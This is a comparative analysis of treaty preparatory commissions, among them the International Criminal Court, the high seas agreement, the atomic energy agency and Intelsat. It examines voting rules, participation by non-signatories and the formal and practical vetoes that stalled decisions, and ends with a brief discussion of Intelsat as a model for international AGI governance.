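The United States could have attended the seabed commission as an observer but chose not to. Two later commissions let states that had not signed the treaty take part in decisions, not just observe. The International Criminal Court's commission allowed this throughout its existence, and the United States made full use of it. The commission for the high seas agreement allowed it only until a fixed date, and Russia, which had not signed, pressed for more.

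### The Criminal Court commission, 1999-2002

The International Criminal Court tries individuals for crimes such as genocide and war crimes. A conference in Rome adopted its statute on 17 July 1998 by 120 votes to 7, with 21 abstentions. The conference did not record how each country voted, but the United States and China said they had voted no.

Resolution F, annexed to the Final Act of the Rome conference, created the preparatory commission for the Criminal Court. It gave a seat to every state that had signed the Final Act and to any other state invited to the conference. The United States and China could therefore be full members of the commission even though they had opposed the court.

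The commission held ten sessions in New York between February 1999 and July 2002. Resolution F gave it until 30 June 2000 to draft two documents the Court's judges would need. The Elements of Crimes sets out what a prosecutor must prove for each offence, and the Rules of Procedure and Evidence govern investigations and trials. Members finished both on time and approved them by consensus. They failed to define the crime of aggression, and the parties did not agree on a definition until 2010.

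In Rome, the United States had pressed for the Elements of Crimes because it wanted precise definitions that would protect soldiers from vague charges. It brought a complete draft to the commission's first session. Its larger aim was to keep Americans out of the Court's reach. Under the statute, the Court can try a citizen of a country that never joined if the crime took place on a party's territory. The commission could not change this rule, so American negotiators looked for protection in the documents it could write.

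The United States got part of what it wanted. Article 98 of the statute stops the Court from asking a country to hand over a suspect if that would break certain agreements with the suspect's government. In June 2000 members accepted Rule 195, which confirms that the Court may not proceed with such a request. Supporters of the Court later argued that Article 98 covered only arrangements such as those for troops stationed abroad, but the rule contains no such limit. The United States also wanted the Court's agreement with the UN to protect citizens of countries outside the statute, and members refused.

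President Clinton signed the statute on 31 December 2000, the last possible day, but advised his successor not to send it to the Senate until the remaining American concerns were met. On 6 May 2002 the Bush administration told the UN that the United States did not intend to become a party. The statute took effect that July without the United States or China. The administration then asked other governments to promise, under Article 98, not to surrender Americans to the Court, and about a hundred eventually did.

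In September 2002 the parties adopted the commission's drafts of both documents, so the Court began work with rules that the United States had helped write and a concession it had obtained, but without American support.

### Who could decide on the high seas

The high seas agreement provides for protected areas in international waters, environmental assessments of activities there, and the sharing of benefits from marine genetic resources. Russia dissociated itself from the consensus when states adopted the text in 2023. The UN General Assembly created the preparatory commission in April 2024 through resolution 78/272.

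The UN General Assembly resolution *Agreement under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea* (2024), which Singapore drafted, opened the commission to every member of the UN or its specialised agencies and to every party to the law of the sea convention. All of them could take part in decisions until 20 September 2025 or the agreement's entry into force, whichever came first. After that, only signatories and parties could take part, and at the first conference only parties can.

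The commission also had to leave decisions on its recommendations until its final meeting, which took place in March and April 2026, six months after the cut-off. Governments that had not signed therefore had no part in deciding what to recommend. They had equal rights in matters such as choosing the chairs and setting the timetable, and they could argue over the drafts in two of the three sessions.

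The commission used the procedure of the conference that had negotiated the agreement. Like the test-ban commission's procedure, it allowed a two-thirds vote on matters of substance when consensus failed. The UN provided staff and meeting services, and a voluntary fund helped developing countries attend.

### Russia's case for equal rights

Before the Assembly adopted the resolution, Russia tried to remove the cut-off with an amendment giving all UN members equal rights in the commission's decisions, whether or not they had joined the agreement. According to the record of the UN General Assembly's *73rd plenary meeting* (2024), the Russian delegate called the cut-off discriminatory and contrary to the sovereign equality of states. She objected to the General Assembly drawing this distinction, but accepted that it would have caused no difficulty if a body set up under the agreement itself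 had drawn it.

The European Union wanted the seabed commission's stricter rule, which kept non-signatories out of decisions from the start, but it accepted the later cut-off as a compromise. Vanuatu, speaking for Pacific island states, stressed that every delegation could present proposals whether or not it had signed. The Caribbean states supported the compromise but said it should not set a precedent.

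The Assembly rejected Russia's amendment by 120 votes to 5, with 32 abstentions. The United States voted against it and China abstained. A second Russian amendment, meant to remove what Russia called politicised views of the agreement, lost by 116 votes to 6. The Assembly then adopted the resolution by 164 votes to 2, with Russia and Syria against. China and the United States voted for it.

Russia had a point about the forum, since the UN serviced the commission and the General Assembly does not usually distinguish between its members by which treaties they have signed. But the commission was drafting rules that only the parties would have to follow and pay for. If all states had kept an equal vote to the end, a government with no intention of joining could have helped choose rules that would not bind it.

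### What the three powers did in the sessions

Russia had warned that it would not regard the commission as a proper subsidiary body of the Assembly if its amendment failed, but it attended the first session in April 2025. There it repeatedly questioned provisions of the agreement, and the chairs once had to remind delegates that the talks were meant to be forward-looking, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 14–25 April 2025* (2025). The chairs still gave Russia the floor every time it asked.

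Russia wanted to let all parties to the law of the sea convention take part in meetings of the new agreement's bodies, even if they had not joined the agreement. It also wanted those bodies to decide by consensus. Together, the two proposals might have given Russia much of the influence of a party without the obligations. Russia also argued that protected areas could become political, or that only rich countries would be able to propose them.

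China had signed the agreement and was a party by the third session. In April 2025 it asked the commission to start with the rules the first conference would need, and it wanted decisions to continue to be made by consensus once the agreement was in operation. China, which has several maritime disputes, also called for language to keep the conference from dealing with disputed waters.

China also supported a bureau (the group of officers that helps run the conference) with seats for small island states and the least developed countries. But it wanted the allocation of seats to reflect the sizes of the regional groups, according to the United Nations' *Preparatory Commission for Entry into Force of BBNJ*. It was cautious about online meetings and opposed term limits for bureau members.

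The United States signed in September 2023 but has not ratified. As a signatory, it kept its right to take part in the commission's decisions after the cut-off and could have objected to a consensus. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23 March* (2026) names many governments that reserved their positions on the last day of the final session, but the United States is not among them. Unless it ratifies, it can attend the first conference only as an observer.

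Russia, by then an observer, told delegates on the last day that it would have dissociated itself from the consensus if it had been taking part in decisions. It called the documents unbalanced.

### What the final session settled

At the third session, from 23 March to 2 April 2026, members approved a draft understanding with the Global Environment Facility, an international fund that will help finance the agreement. They also approved terms for a voluntary fund to pay for delegates' travel, and agreed to develop a prototype of the clearing-house, the online platform through which parties will share information.

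Another fund, the agreement's special fund to help developing countries, took more negotiation. Some governments wanted every party to help design it, while others preferred a small committee that could work faster. Members recommended a committee of 35, which would meet four times in person and propose the fund's founding document to the second conference.

The commission did not agree on three sets of rules that the conference needs for its ordinary work. It sent all three forward with square brackets around the disputed passages.

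The first set is the conference's own rules of procedure. States disagreed over how the EU should vote on behalf of its members. Egypt and Türkiye wanted the rule to refer to members "present and voting", which would probably prevent the EU from casting votes for governments whose delegates were not in the room. Iceland, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Norway replied that the agreement had already settled this. Seventeen landlocked developing countries wanted their own seat on the bureau, and Japan and Türkiye wanted a right to request secret ballots.

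The second set covers the subsidiary bodies, which will advise the conference on science, money, compliance and other subjects. Members left the size and composition of these bodies in brackets. The draft gives each of the five largest contributors a seat on the finance committee, as the seabed Authority does, but at least one regional delegation objected. If consensus fails, the bodies would adopt their recommendations by a two-thirds vote.

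The third set is the financial rules. The draft bases contributions on the UN scale and limits any party's share to 22 per cent of the budget. China pays about a fifth of the UN's regular budget, so with the United States outside the treaty, this cap would probably apply to China. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 18–29 August 2025* (2025), members at the second session discussed suspending voting rights after two or four years of unpaid dues, but several opposed any punishment, especially for developing countries.

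Much of the disagreement had little to do with the sea. Palau, speaking for small island states, complained that members had spent their time on "disputes of other arenas" and that red lines had appeared suddenly and then moved. The disagreements over the EU's votes and over how to refer to Indigenous peoples came from other negotiations, and excluding the governments that had not signed did not remove them.

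### Why every party has a veto over the rules

Article 47 of the agreement requires the conference to adopt its rules of procedure and financial rules by consensus. The agreement allows a two-thirds vote on most later decisions when consensus fails, but not on these rules. A single party can therefore block them by formally objecting, for example over secret ballots or a seat on the bureau.

The requirement also weakened the commission. Its members could have voted on the disputed rules, but winning a vote would have achieved little, since any party on the losing side could object again at the conference. At the start of the third session, the chairs told delegates there was no reason to think their differences would be easier to resolve later. The chairs were probably right, but the members holding out had no strong reason to settle early.

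Vetoing the conference's rules would not necessarily stop the agreement from working, because the conference can use the rules of the conference that negotiated the treaty until it adopts its own. A deadlock would change little for governments content with the old rules. It would mainly hurt those that want something the old rules lack, such as online meetings to approve emergency measures for the ocean.

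Members also disagreed about how the conference could later change its rules. Some wanted to allow amendments only by consensus, while others suggested majorities ranging from simple to four-fifths. The draft required three-quarters, and India and Saudi Arabia reserved their positions. The table shows how many votes would defeat an amendment if 100 parties voted.

| Rule for amending the rules of procedure | No votes needed to defeat an amendment |
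|---|---|
| Simple majority | 50 |
| Two-thirds | 34 |
| Three-quarters (the draft) | 26 |
| Four-fifths | 21 |
| Consensus | 1 |

A group of delegations rejected a four-fifths threshold because it would give a few parties a veto over procedure. A three-quarters threshold is only slightly easier to meet. Any compromise that gets through the first conference is therefore likely to last, which gives governments another reason to hold out now.

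### Disputed waters

The most serious disagreement was over Article 18, which bars the conference from considering protected areas in waters under national jurisdiction, including disputed waters. Some governments wanted a procedure for enforcing this rule. Many others thought the article was clear enough and feared that a procedure would lead the conference to judge territorial disputes.

Under the draft rule, a state may notify the secretariat that it thinks a proposed protected area raises concerns under Article 18. The conference may then consider the proposal, but it may not decide on it if Article 18 applies. The difficulty is who judges whether the article applies. If a notification alone were enough to prevent a decision, one government could stop a protected area by claiming a dispute.

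The draft refers to a "state" rather than a "party", so a government outside the agreement might also be able to use the procedure. El Salvador said this should be possible. The Philippines replied that no rule on Article 18 could create a veto, and joined Brazil, Argentina, Chile, Egypt, India and Saudi Arabia in reserving its position. Brazil and Chile complained that they had received the text too late to study it.

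This is the clearest way governments outside the agreement could weaken it. But they were not the only ones with this concern, since China had asked for rules on disputed waters as early as the first session. Governments with territorial disputes would probably have wanted such a rule even if the commission had excluded non-signatories.

### The dispute over observers

States outside the agreement will need only to give written notice to observe the conference. Delegates argued mostly about other observers, including scientists, campaign groups, Indigenous peoples and other international bodies. At the first session, China wanted to sort observers by legal status, with signatories and non-signatories in separate groups. By the second session, delegates had three options before them, and small island states questioned the broadest, according to the United Nations.

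At the third session, many members agreed that relevant international bodies should have access unless two-thirds of the parties objected. Many wanted to admit other groups only if no party objected. Opponents pointed out that this would let one government exclude a critic, although the agreement bars "unduly restrictive" rules on observers. Some proposed that it should take two-thirds of the parties to exclude anyone, and a few preferred one-third.

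Singapore offered a compromise on the last day. The conference would first see whether anyone objected to an applicant and then decide by a simple majority, as on other matters of procedure. One government could force a vote under this rule but could not keep an observer out by itself. Türkiye still reserved its position, so the question will go to the conference.

The compromise seems sensible because it lets governments raise a real concern about an applicant without giving them a veto. It would also apply to groups that know the subject well. A record number of observers registered for the third session, and campaign groups asked members to close meetings only in exceptional circumstances.

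### China's bid for the secretariat

In January 2026, as the agreement took effect, China offered to host the secretariat in Xiamen. Belgium had already offered Brussels, and Chile Valparaíso. All three presented their bids at the third session. The Group of 77 and China wanted the secretariat in a developing country, which favoured Xiamen and Valparaíso.

On 6 November Belgium and Chile merged their bids, which they said would help the conference reach a decision. The secretariat would be in Valparaíso, while Brussels would host the clearing-house's technical infrastructure and meetings of the subsidiary bodies. *One Secretariat, Two Continents?* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, argues that the choice of host could affect staffing, funding and early informal influence over the agenda.

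China objected within a week. Its foreign ministry said that the joint bid violated the terms of the agreement, procedural justice and established international practice, according to People's Daily Online's *BBNJ secretariat site selection* (2026). The agreement refers to a "seat" in the singular, but it is less clear whether this forbids placing some functions elsewhere. *Belgium-Chile alliance in race against China on BBNJ Agreement seen as ‘betrayal’* (Fan and Zhang, 2026) quotes a researcher at a Chinese government institute who compared the merger to collusion between bidders. However, Belgium and Chile are free to combine their bids, and parties that dislike the result can vote for Xiamen.

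The commission recommended a secret ballot if the parties cannot reach consensus on the host. A winner needs two-thirds of the parties present and voting, and the candidate with the fewest votes drops out after each round. This procedure was better suited to the earlier contest between three cities, because with only two bids left, neither can be eliminated. If 100 parties vote, 34 supporters of either Xiamen or the joint bid could block the other. The parties would then have to keep voting until enough of them changed their minds or one side withdrew.

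allAfrica's *Accord sur la «Biodiversity Beyond National Jurisdiction»* (2026) confirmed in late November that the first conference will meet in New York from 11 to 22 January 2027. The conference has therefore not yet decided anything, including the host or the rules. The agreement required it to meet within a year of taking effect, and it will open six days before that deadline.

### Whether openness brought doubters closer

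The Criminal Court provides the best evidence that letting non-signatories take part encouraged them to sign. The United States voted against the statute in 1998, joined the consensus on the Court's two main working documents in 2000, and signed the statute six months later. Clinton said that signing would let the United States influence how the Court developed. It seems unlikely that he would have signed if his negotiators had not taken part in the commission during those two years.

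But the change did not last. The new Bush administration judged that the same documents did not protect Americans well enough. Members had made a real concession to a government that then campaigned against the Court. Rule 195 probably did not cause that campaign, since Article 98 was already in the statute, but it gave the United States a more convenient text to rely on.

The high seas agreement gained many members while its commission was at work. It had 89 signatories and four ratifications when the Assembly created the commission, and EJIL: Talk! counted 145 signatories and 105 parties by November 2026. Open sessions may have helped some governments decide to join, but the cut-off is at least as good an explanation, because the agreement closed for signature on the same day governments outside it lost their say in the commission. Ratification campaigns and a UN ocean conference in June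 2025 also encouraged governments to join.

China's record is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about admitting governments that have not signed, because China had signed before the commission existed. It abstained on Russia's amendment, worked on the rules as a signatory, ratified, and then offered to host the secretariat. China would have had the same opportunities in a commission limited to signatories.

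Russia is the better test, and the commission's openness did not bring it closer to the agreement. It voted against the commission at the start and denounced the results at the end. It also had little effect on the outcome. The draft rules keep the two-thirds vote and let governments outside the agreement attend only as observers, although Russia had proposed otherwise on both points. Its interventions took up time at the first session, but the disputes that blocked the rules in April 2026 involved governments that could take part in the decision, including Chile, one of the first countries to ratify.

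On this evidence, letting states that had not signed speak did little harm, but letting them share in consensus to the end did more. The United States could obtain Rule 195 partly because the Criminal Court's commission wanted its agreement as well as its advice. Russia had two sessions to persuade the others, and when it failed, they could go on without its consent. The high seas rule was safer for a treaty that could take effect without the states that doubted it. It would have been less useful to the Criminal Court's supporters in 2000, who still hoped to win over the United States and badly wanted its help in making arrests and gathering evidence.

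## Small founding groups and unequal votes: the atomic energy agency and Intelsat

The commissions for the test ban, chemical weapons, the seabed, the Criminal Court and the high seas were open to almost any government, and each member had one vote. Governments have also tried smaller groups and unequal votes. The preparatory commission of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had 18 members, including the United States and the Soviet Union, and finished in less than a year during the Cold War. Intelsat, which owned a global system of communications satellites, gave its members votes in proportion to their investment.

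### Eighteen seats on the atomic energy commission

President Eisenhower proposed the agency in December 1953. Its purpose was to spread the peaceful uses of nuclear energy and make sure, as far as it could, that countries did not use its help for military purposes. Eight states, including the United States and Britain, published a draft statute in August 1955. The Soviet Union, which had been negotiating separately with the United States, then joined the group, along with Brazil, Czechoslovakia and India. The twelve states revised the draft in Washington in early 1956, and a conference of more than 80 states adopted the final text unanimously that October.

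An annex to the IAEA Statute created the preparatory commission on 26 October 1956, the day the Statute opened for signature. The annex named the twelve states that had negotiated the draft as members, and the conference chose the other six: Argentina, Egypt, Indonesia, Japan, Pakistan and Peru. Eighty states signed the Statute, so more than 60 signatories had no seat.

The choice of these six was a concession to the many African and Asian governments that thought the Statute gave them too few places on the Board of Governors, the body that takes most of the agency's decisions. *Atoms for Peace* (Bechhoefer and Stein, 1957) reports that an amendment to increase African and Middle Eastern representation failed on a tie of 26 to 26. The negotiating states refused to reopen the formula for the Board, but all the elected seats on the commission went to Asian, African and Latin American countries.

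The commission included the United States and the Soviet Union, the two main rivals of the day, but not the People's Republic of China, one of today's main rivals. China's communist government could not sign the Statute because it belonged to neither the UN nor any of its specialised agencies.

### How the two sides reached agreement

The annex let the commission write its own rules of procedure. Members unanimously approved their main report, which covered the agency's programme, staff and budget. On harder questions, the leading powers sometimes agreed on a text in private and then presented it to the others.

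They did so on 20 September 1957, when members were stuck on how the agency's General Conference, in which every member has one vote, should elect part of the Board by region. The American delegate asked for a break. Forty minutes later the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia had a joint proposal, according to the IAEA Preparatory Commission's *Provisional Summary Record of the Sixty-First Meeting* (1957). Under the proposal, votes for a country outside the region concerned would be invalid. The commission's president also read out a statement, which the four had approved, that the conference should take into account which candidates the region's members preferred.

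South Africa objected to the statement, and several other delegations reserved their positions or asked for time to consult their governments. Without calling a vote, the president had the statement recorded as the view of some members and told the others to write to him if their governments objected. The Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia agreed, on condition that an objection to the statement would also reopen the rules. A government that objected only to the statement would therefore have reopened the whole agreement, eleven days before the conference opened.

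This was efficient, but it depended on the other members being willing to accept what the four had agreed. Most of them had good reason to want the agency, because it promised technical help to countries without nuclear industries.

### A loan instead of dues

Members of the IAEA Preparatory Commission paid no assessed contributions. The UN lent the money, and the future agency had to repay it. The *Report of the Preparatory Commission of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1957) put total expenses at $624,000, with $399,000 for the commission and $225,000 for the first General Conference. If the loan ran out, governments could advance more and deduct it from their later contributions.

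No member could therefore pressure the commission by withholding its dues, as the United States later did in the test-ban commission. The loan also spread the cost to every state that joined the agency, including those that had no seat on the commission. But the loan suited a body that everyone expected to be short-lived. If the Statute had never taken effect, no agency would have existed to repay the UN.

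The entry-into-force clause made this unlikely. The Statute needed 18 ratifications, including at least three from Canada, France, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States, so neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could delay its entry into force alone. By the time the General Conference opened on 1 October 1957, 52 of the 80 signatories had ratified, according to the United States Delegation (1957).

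### What the commission settled and what it left

The commission had held only twelve formal meetings by mid-March 1957, according to the British parliamentary record (Hansard, 1957). Six months later it had held 61. Fischer, who was on the commission's staff, writes in *History of the IAEA* that the staff worked "until the small hours seven days a week". They could copy much of what they needed from the UN, such as staff rules and the scale of contributions.

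Members recommended Vienna as the headquarters and a budget of $3,465,000 for 1958. They negotiated a draft agreement with the UN and wrote a first programme, which emphasised training and the use of nuclear techniques in medicine and farming. They also named 13 of the first Board's 23 members, following criteria in the Statute.

| Reason for the seat | Countries named by the commission |
|---|---|
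| Most advanced in nuclear technology | Canada, France, Soviet Union, Britain, United States |
| Most advanced in other regions | Australia, Brazil, India, Japan, South Africa |
| Producers of uranium | Czechoslovakia, Portugal |
| Supplier of technical assistance | Sweden |

All of these except Sweden were members of the commission. The criteria left the commission limited room for favouritism, but membership of the small founding body was clearly associated with a seat on the permanent one. The General Conference elected the remaining ten and then approved all the documents the commission had prepared. The commission closed on 3 October 1957, after just over eleven months.

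It left the choice of the agency's first head to others. Many delegations had expected a scientist from a neutral country, but the United States insisted on Sterling Cole, an American congressman. The Soviet Union recorded its objection but did not demand a vote. Apparently in return, a Czechoslovak diplomat became the Board's first chairman.

More importantly, the commission did not design a system of safeguards, the checks meant to stop countries from diverting nuclear material to weapons. It recommended only that the agency prepare for this work and hire staff, and it assumed in its budget that safeguards would add no cost in the first year. Fischer wrote in a later article that in 1957 and for several years afterwards, the agency "had no safeguards and nothing to safeguard". Countries that supplied nuclear material applied their own bilateral checks or none.

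The atomic energy commission's speed is therefore weak evidence that rivals can quickly agree on inspections. The chemical weapons commission, which did have to try to answer inspection questions, took more than four years and left many of them open. The atomic energy commission also worked from a statute that its leading members had spent years negotiating.

The preparatory commission still achieved a considerable amount. Both sides kept working even though the Soviet invasion of Hungary and the Suez crisis came within days of its creation. The cooperation did not last once the agency was running. Fischer's history reports a senior UN official's remark that the Cold War raged more violently in the agency's Board than in the UN, and cites American insistence on Cole as one reason.

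### Votes in proportion to investment

The negotiators of the IAEA Statute considered weighted voting, which gives members unequal numbers of votes. They dropped it largely because they could not easily compare contributions of different nuclear materials, according to Bechhoefer and Stein. Intelsat did not have this problem because its members contributed money.

The Interim Communications Satellite Committee ran Intelsat from 1964 to 1973. It was an interim governing body rather than a preparatory commission, because its founding agreement was already in force and its job was to build and operate satellites while governments worked out permanent arrangements.

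The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) assigned each government, or a telecommunications body it chose, a share of the costs and the same percentage of the votes. The United States had 61 per cent, Britain 8.4, France and West Germany 6.1 each, Canada 3.75, Australia 2.75, Italy 2.2, and Japan and Switzerland 2 each. Ten smaller European members shared the remaining 5.7 per cent. A member needed at least 1.5 per cent for a place on the committee, but smaller members could combine shares to send a representative.

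The committee had to try for unanimity first. If that failed, a majority of the votes cast was enough on ordinary matters, so the United States could win alone. Fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets, large contracts and satellite launches, required more. The members in favour needed at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member held. With *L* as the largest member's votes, the threshold was

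*L* + 12.5 = 61 + 12.5 = 73.5.

If the committee could not agree within 60 days, the margin fell to 8.5 votes, and the threshold to 69.5, for some decisions about the first satellites and the first stage of global coverage. The table applies the normal and reduced thresholds to a disputed budget item for the first satellites, using the original shares.

| Members in favour | Votes | Passes at first (73.5)? | Passes after 60 days (69.5)? |
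|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 61.0 | No | No |
| United States and Britain | 69.4 | No | No |
| United States, Canada, Australia and Japan | 69.5 | No | Yes |
| United States, France and West Germany | 73.2 | No | Yes |
| United States, Britain and France | 75.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Everyone except the United States | 39.0 | No | No |

The United States could veto every decision in the table, but it needed other members' votes to pass one. The European members held 30.5 votes in total, so together they could block a proposal for 60 days. After that, the United States could pass it with the three other non-European members, whose votes came to exactly 8.5, the lower margin. This match suggests that negotiators chose that margin with this case in mind. With only Britain's support, the United States would have fallen a tenth of a vote short of it.

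### What the formula bought

The agreement took effect on 20 August 1964, the day it opened for signature, because it needed only two governments. Members planned to put a first satellite in place in 1965 and to achieve basic global coverage in late 1967. The American share of the estimated $200 million cost was $122 million. A committee with equal votes might have agreed on the same plan, but persuading the United States to let such a committee decide how to spend its money would have been much harder.

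The link between votes and money also discouraged late payment. A member lost its rights if its payment was three months late, compared with a year in the test-ban commission. After at least three more months, the committee could treat it as having withdrawn. If costs rose above the estimate, a member could decline to pay more, but its share would shrink as others covered the extra cost.

These rules worked partly because the satellite system was a business. Members earned a return on their capital from the charges for using it, so a larger share brought a larger return as well as more votes.

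### What it cost

The formula made it difficult for other countries to gain much influence later. Existing members had to give up part of their shares to newcomers, but all newcomers together could hold no more than 17 per cent. Even at that limit, the United States would have kept 83 per cent of its original share, or about 50.6 per cent of the votes.

The Soviet Union did not sign the interim agreement. Its suspicion of an American-led system was probably reason enough, but the voting rules would also have given it little influence. Even if it had joined as the only newcomer and received the full 17 per cent, the remaining members, excluding the United States, would have held about 32 per cent. The United States would have needed only 12.5 of those votes to pass a major decision over Soviet opposition. Intersputnik's *Establishment Agreement* set up a separate Soviet-led organisation with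 its own satellite system.

Management was the greatest source of friction among Intelsat's members. The Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), an American company, cast the American votes and managed the system for everyone. The committee set general policy and had to approve contracts above $500,000, but Comsat prepared the budgets and recommended which satellites to build. European governments resented this arrangement because they had wanted a system that was not American-owned.

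The agreement also required Comsat to spread contracts among members in proportion to their shares, but only when bids were comparable in quality, price and delivery time. The rule probably did little to help European companies that could not yet match their American competitors.

The interim agreement required a report on permanent arrangements by January 1969, and its members hoped to have them in force a year later. A conference opened in Washington in February 1969, but the permanent organisation did not begin until 1973. According to *Intelsat 12*, an online encyclopedia article, the hardest question was how to move management from a national company to the organisation itself. The United States could wait, because the interim rules stayed in force until governments replaced them.

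The permanent agreement, which opened for signature in August 1971, ended the interim terms, including the 17 per cent limit on newcomers that had protected the American majority. The American share could then fall below half as other countries' shares grew. The transfer to full international control took until 1980. European governments got much of what they wanted, but only after the United States had led the system through its first years.

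### Intelsat as a model for advanced AI

Some writers think a similar bargain could work for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, Hadshar (2025), writing with the philosopher William MacAskill, notes that earlier proposals were usually modelled on the Manhattan Project or CERN, the European physics laboratory. The two argue that Intelsat is a useful comparison because AGI will probably have mainly commercial uses. In their view, Intelsat showed that several countries could build a strategically important technology together, and that both the United States and its allies gained more than if the United States had acted alone.

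A later proposal, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, draws heavily on this model. A small group of democracies would found a joint project with a monopoly on developing AGI, and the United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes. The project's rules would make it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship.

A reader of the forum version of *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance* objected that a project shared among several countries could hardly stop the technology from spreading. This is a serious problem for a body that builds AI, but it would matter less for one that only checks compliance, though that body would also have secrets to protect.

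The main objection to using Intelsat as a model for verification is that it never had two rivals as members. Its largest member led a group of mostly friendly governments, and the Soviet Union stayed outside. This does not rule out the proposals for a joint project among democracies, which do not depend on Chinese membership, but a verification body would need both China and the United States. It would also have no satellite time to sell, so governments would have less reason to buy a large share.

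The voting formula would also work differently with two large members. Suppose the United States and China each held 40 per cent of the votes and other countries together held 20. A major decision would need 52.5 votes, and either power could reach 60 with the support of all the smaller members. Either could therefore lose a vote on inspections of its own data centres.

Both powers would have a veto only if the other countries together held less than 12.5 per cent of the votes, leaving each power with more than 43.75 per cent. The other members could then neither block a decision the two had agreed on nor help one of them outvote the other. In practice, the body would be close to the two-state council that some writers have proposed for AI, except that other governments would pay for seats without being able to change a major decision.

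## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Intelsat's voting formula gave the United States a veto. In the test-ban commission, the United States has one of 187 votes, but its late payments have probably delayed more work than any vote it has cast. The first table shows who could decide in each of the seven bodies, and the second gives a dispute that stalled in each.

| Body | Who could decide | Observers and others without a say | Decision rule | United States | China or Soviet Union |
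|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban, since 1996 | All signatories (now 187) | Non-signatories due to host stations; UN bodies | Consensus, then two-thirds | Member, has not ratified | China: member, has not ratified |
| Chemical weapons, 1993–97 | All signatories (160 in 1996) | Non-signatories | Consensus; members never voted | Member, ratified just in time | China: member, ratified in time |
| Seabed, 1983–94 | States that signed or joined the Convention | States that signed only the Final Act | Consensus sought first | Stayed away | Both members |
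| Criminal Court, 1999–2002 | States that signed the Final Act or were invited to Rome | Hardly any government | Consensus in practice | Member, later rejected the statute | China: entitled to a seat, never joined the Court |
| High seas, 2024–26 | All UN members until September 2025, then signatories and parties | After that date, states that had not signed | Consensus, then two-thirds | Signatory | China: signatory, then party |
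| Atomic energy, 1956–57 | 18 states | More than 60 other signatories | Members' own rules; main report unanimous | Member | Soviet Union: member; China could not sign |
| Intelsat committee, 1964–73 | Investors with at least 1.5 per cent, alone or jointly | Smaller investors acting alone | Unanimity sought first, then votes by investment | 61 per cent of votes at first | Soviet Union: stayed out |

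| Body | What stalled | What broke the stall |
|---|---|---|
| Test ban | Choice of an executive secretary | A fifth round of voting, ten weeks before the post fell vacant |
| Chemical weapons | List of inspection equipment | A compromise at the first conference, a month before inspections |
| Seabed | Mining rules | Talks outside the commission, which led to a second treaty |
| Criminal Court | Definition of aggression | The parties agreed on one in 2010 |
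| High seas | The future conference's rules of procedure | Nothing yet; the conference opens in January 2027 |
| Atomic energy | Rules for electing part of the Board | A private deal among four governments, eleven days before the General Conference |
| Intelsat committee | Permanent arrangements | A 1971 agreement that moved control away from the United States in stages |

### How many votes it takes to block

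If all 187 members of the test-ban commission vote on a matter of substance, 125 must vote yes for it to pass, and 63 can block it. Both numbers fall when members stay away, abstain or lose their vote over unpaid dues. The CTBTO rules of procedure set the quorum at a majority of the members, now 94.

| Situation | Yes and no votes cast | Yes votes needed | No votes needed to block |
|---|---|---|---|
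| Every member votes | 187 | 125 | 63 |
| Floyd's appointment, May 2021 | 144 | 96 | 49 |
| Every member with voting rights in October 2020 votes | 123 | 82 | 42 |
| Only the minimum quorum attends, and all vote | 94 | 63 | 32 |
| Canada's list of debtors, October 2020 | 72 | 48 | 25 |

The last row is lower than the quorum row because the quorum rule counts the members present, whether or not they vote. By Kimball's figures, only 88 members voted or abstained on Canada's list, although the quorum was 93. Some delegations were presumably present but did not take part, perhaps because they had lost their voting rights.

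The United States and China have two votes between them. To block a proposal, they would need 61 other governments to join them if every member voted, or 30 if only a quorum did.

The test-ban commission adapts the UN scale of contributions, as does the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). FAO's *Regular Programme Contributions* (2026) lists the United States as responsible for 22 per cent of FAO's budget and China for 20 per cent. At those rates, the two governments would owe the commission about $31 million and $28 million a year, or roughly two-fifths of its budget, though together they have about 1 per cent of the votes.

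### Vetoes outside the voting rules

A government has a formal veto if the rules let it defeat a decision, alone or with enough allies. It has a practical veto if it can stop the work by withholding something no vote can force it to provide, such as money, data, access to its territory or ratification.

Money is the most visible of these in the test-ban commission. At the end of 2025 the United States had paid only part of its dues for the year, according to CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2025). China, Japan, Germany, Britain and France had all paid in full, so the United States probably accounts for most of that year's shortfall of about $22 million. By 9 August 2026 China had paid part of its 2026 dues. CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2026) did not list the United States as having paid in full or in part, which suggests that it had paid nothing.

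The United States may not be withholding payment in protest against the test-ban treaty, since by the end of August it had also paid FAO nothing for 2026 and still owed money from earlier years. But the commission has to save cash whatever the reason.

Withholding money more often slows a programme than stops it. More than a fifth of the commission's 2007 budget went unpaid, but the number of certified stations had just passed 200. CTBTO named Argentina, Brazil, Colombia and Iran among the debtors, as well as the United States.

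Refusing to ratify is a much stronger veto. Nine of the states that must ratify the test-ban treaty before it can enter into force still have not done so, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026), and any one of them can block it indefinitely.

Control over access and data falls in between. According to CTBTO, only 50 of the 89 countries that host monitoring facilities have signed an agreement or arrangement with the commission on how it may work there, and 42 of these are in force. The agreements exempt the commission from taxes and customs duties, which helps it get spare parts to a station quickly. The commission can run a station without such an agreement, but it cannot make a government sign one. It also cannot make a host keep sending data, as the American complaints about China's stations illustrate.

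The disputes in the second table involved both kinds of veto. Formal vetoes delayed the choice of an executive secretary, because more than a third of those voting refused to accept Floyd until the last round. Formal vetoes also deadlocked the high seas conference's rules, because any party can block them. The Criminal Court's commission approved its main texts by consensus, so formal objections were probably enough to leave aggression undefined.

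India's objection to the chemical weapons equipment list was also formal, but the other parties could probably have outvoted it. They may have compromised because inspectors need the cooperation of the country they visit, which gave India a practical veto as well.

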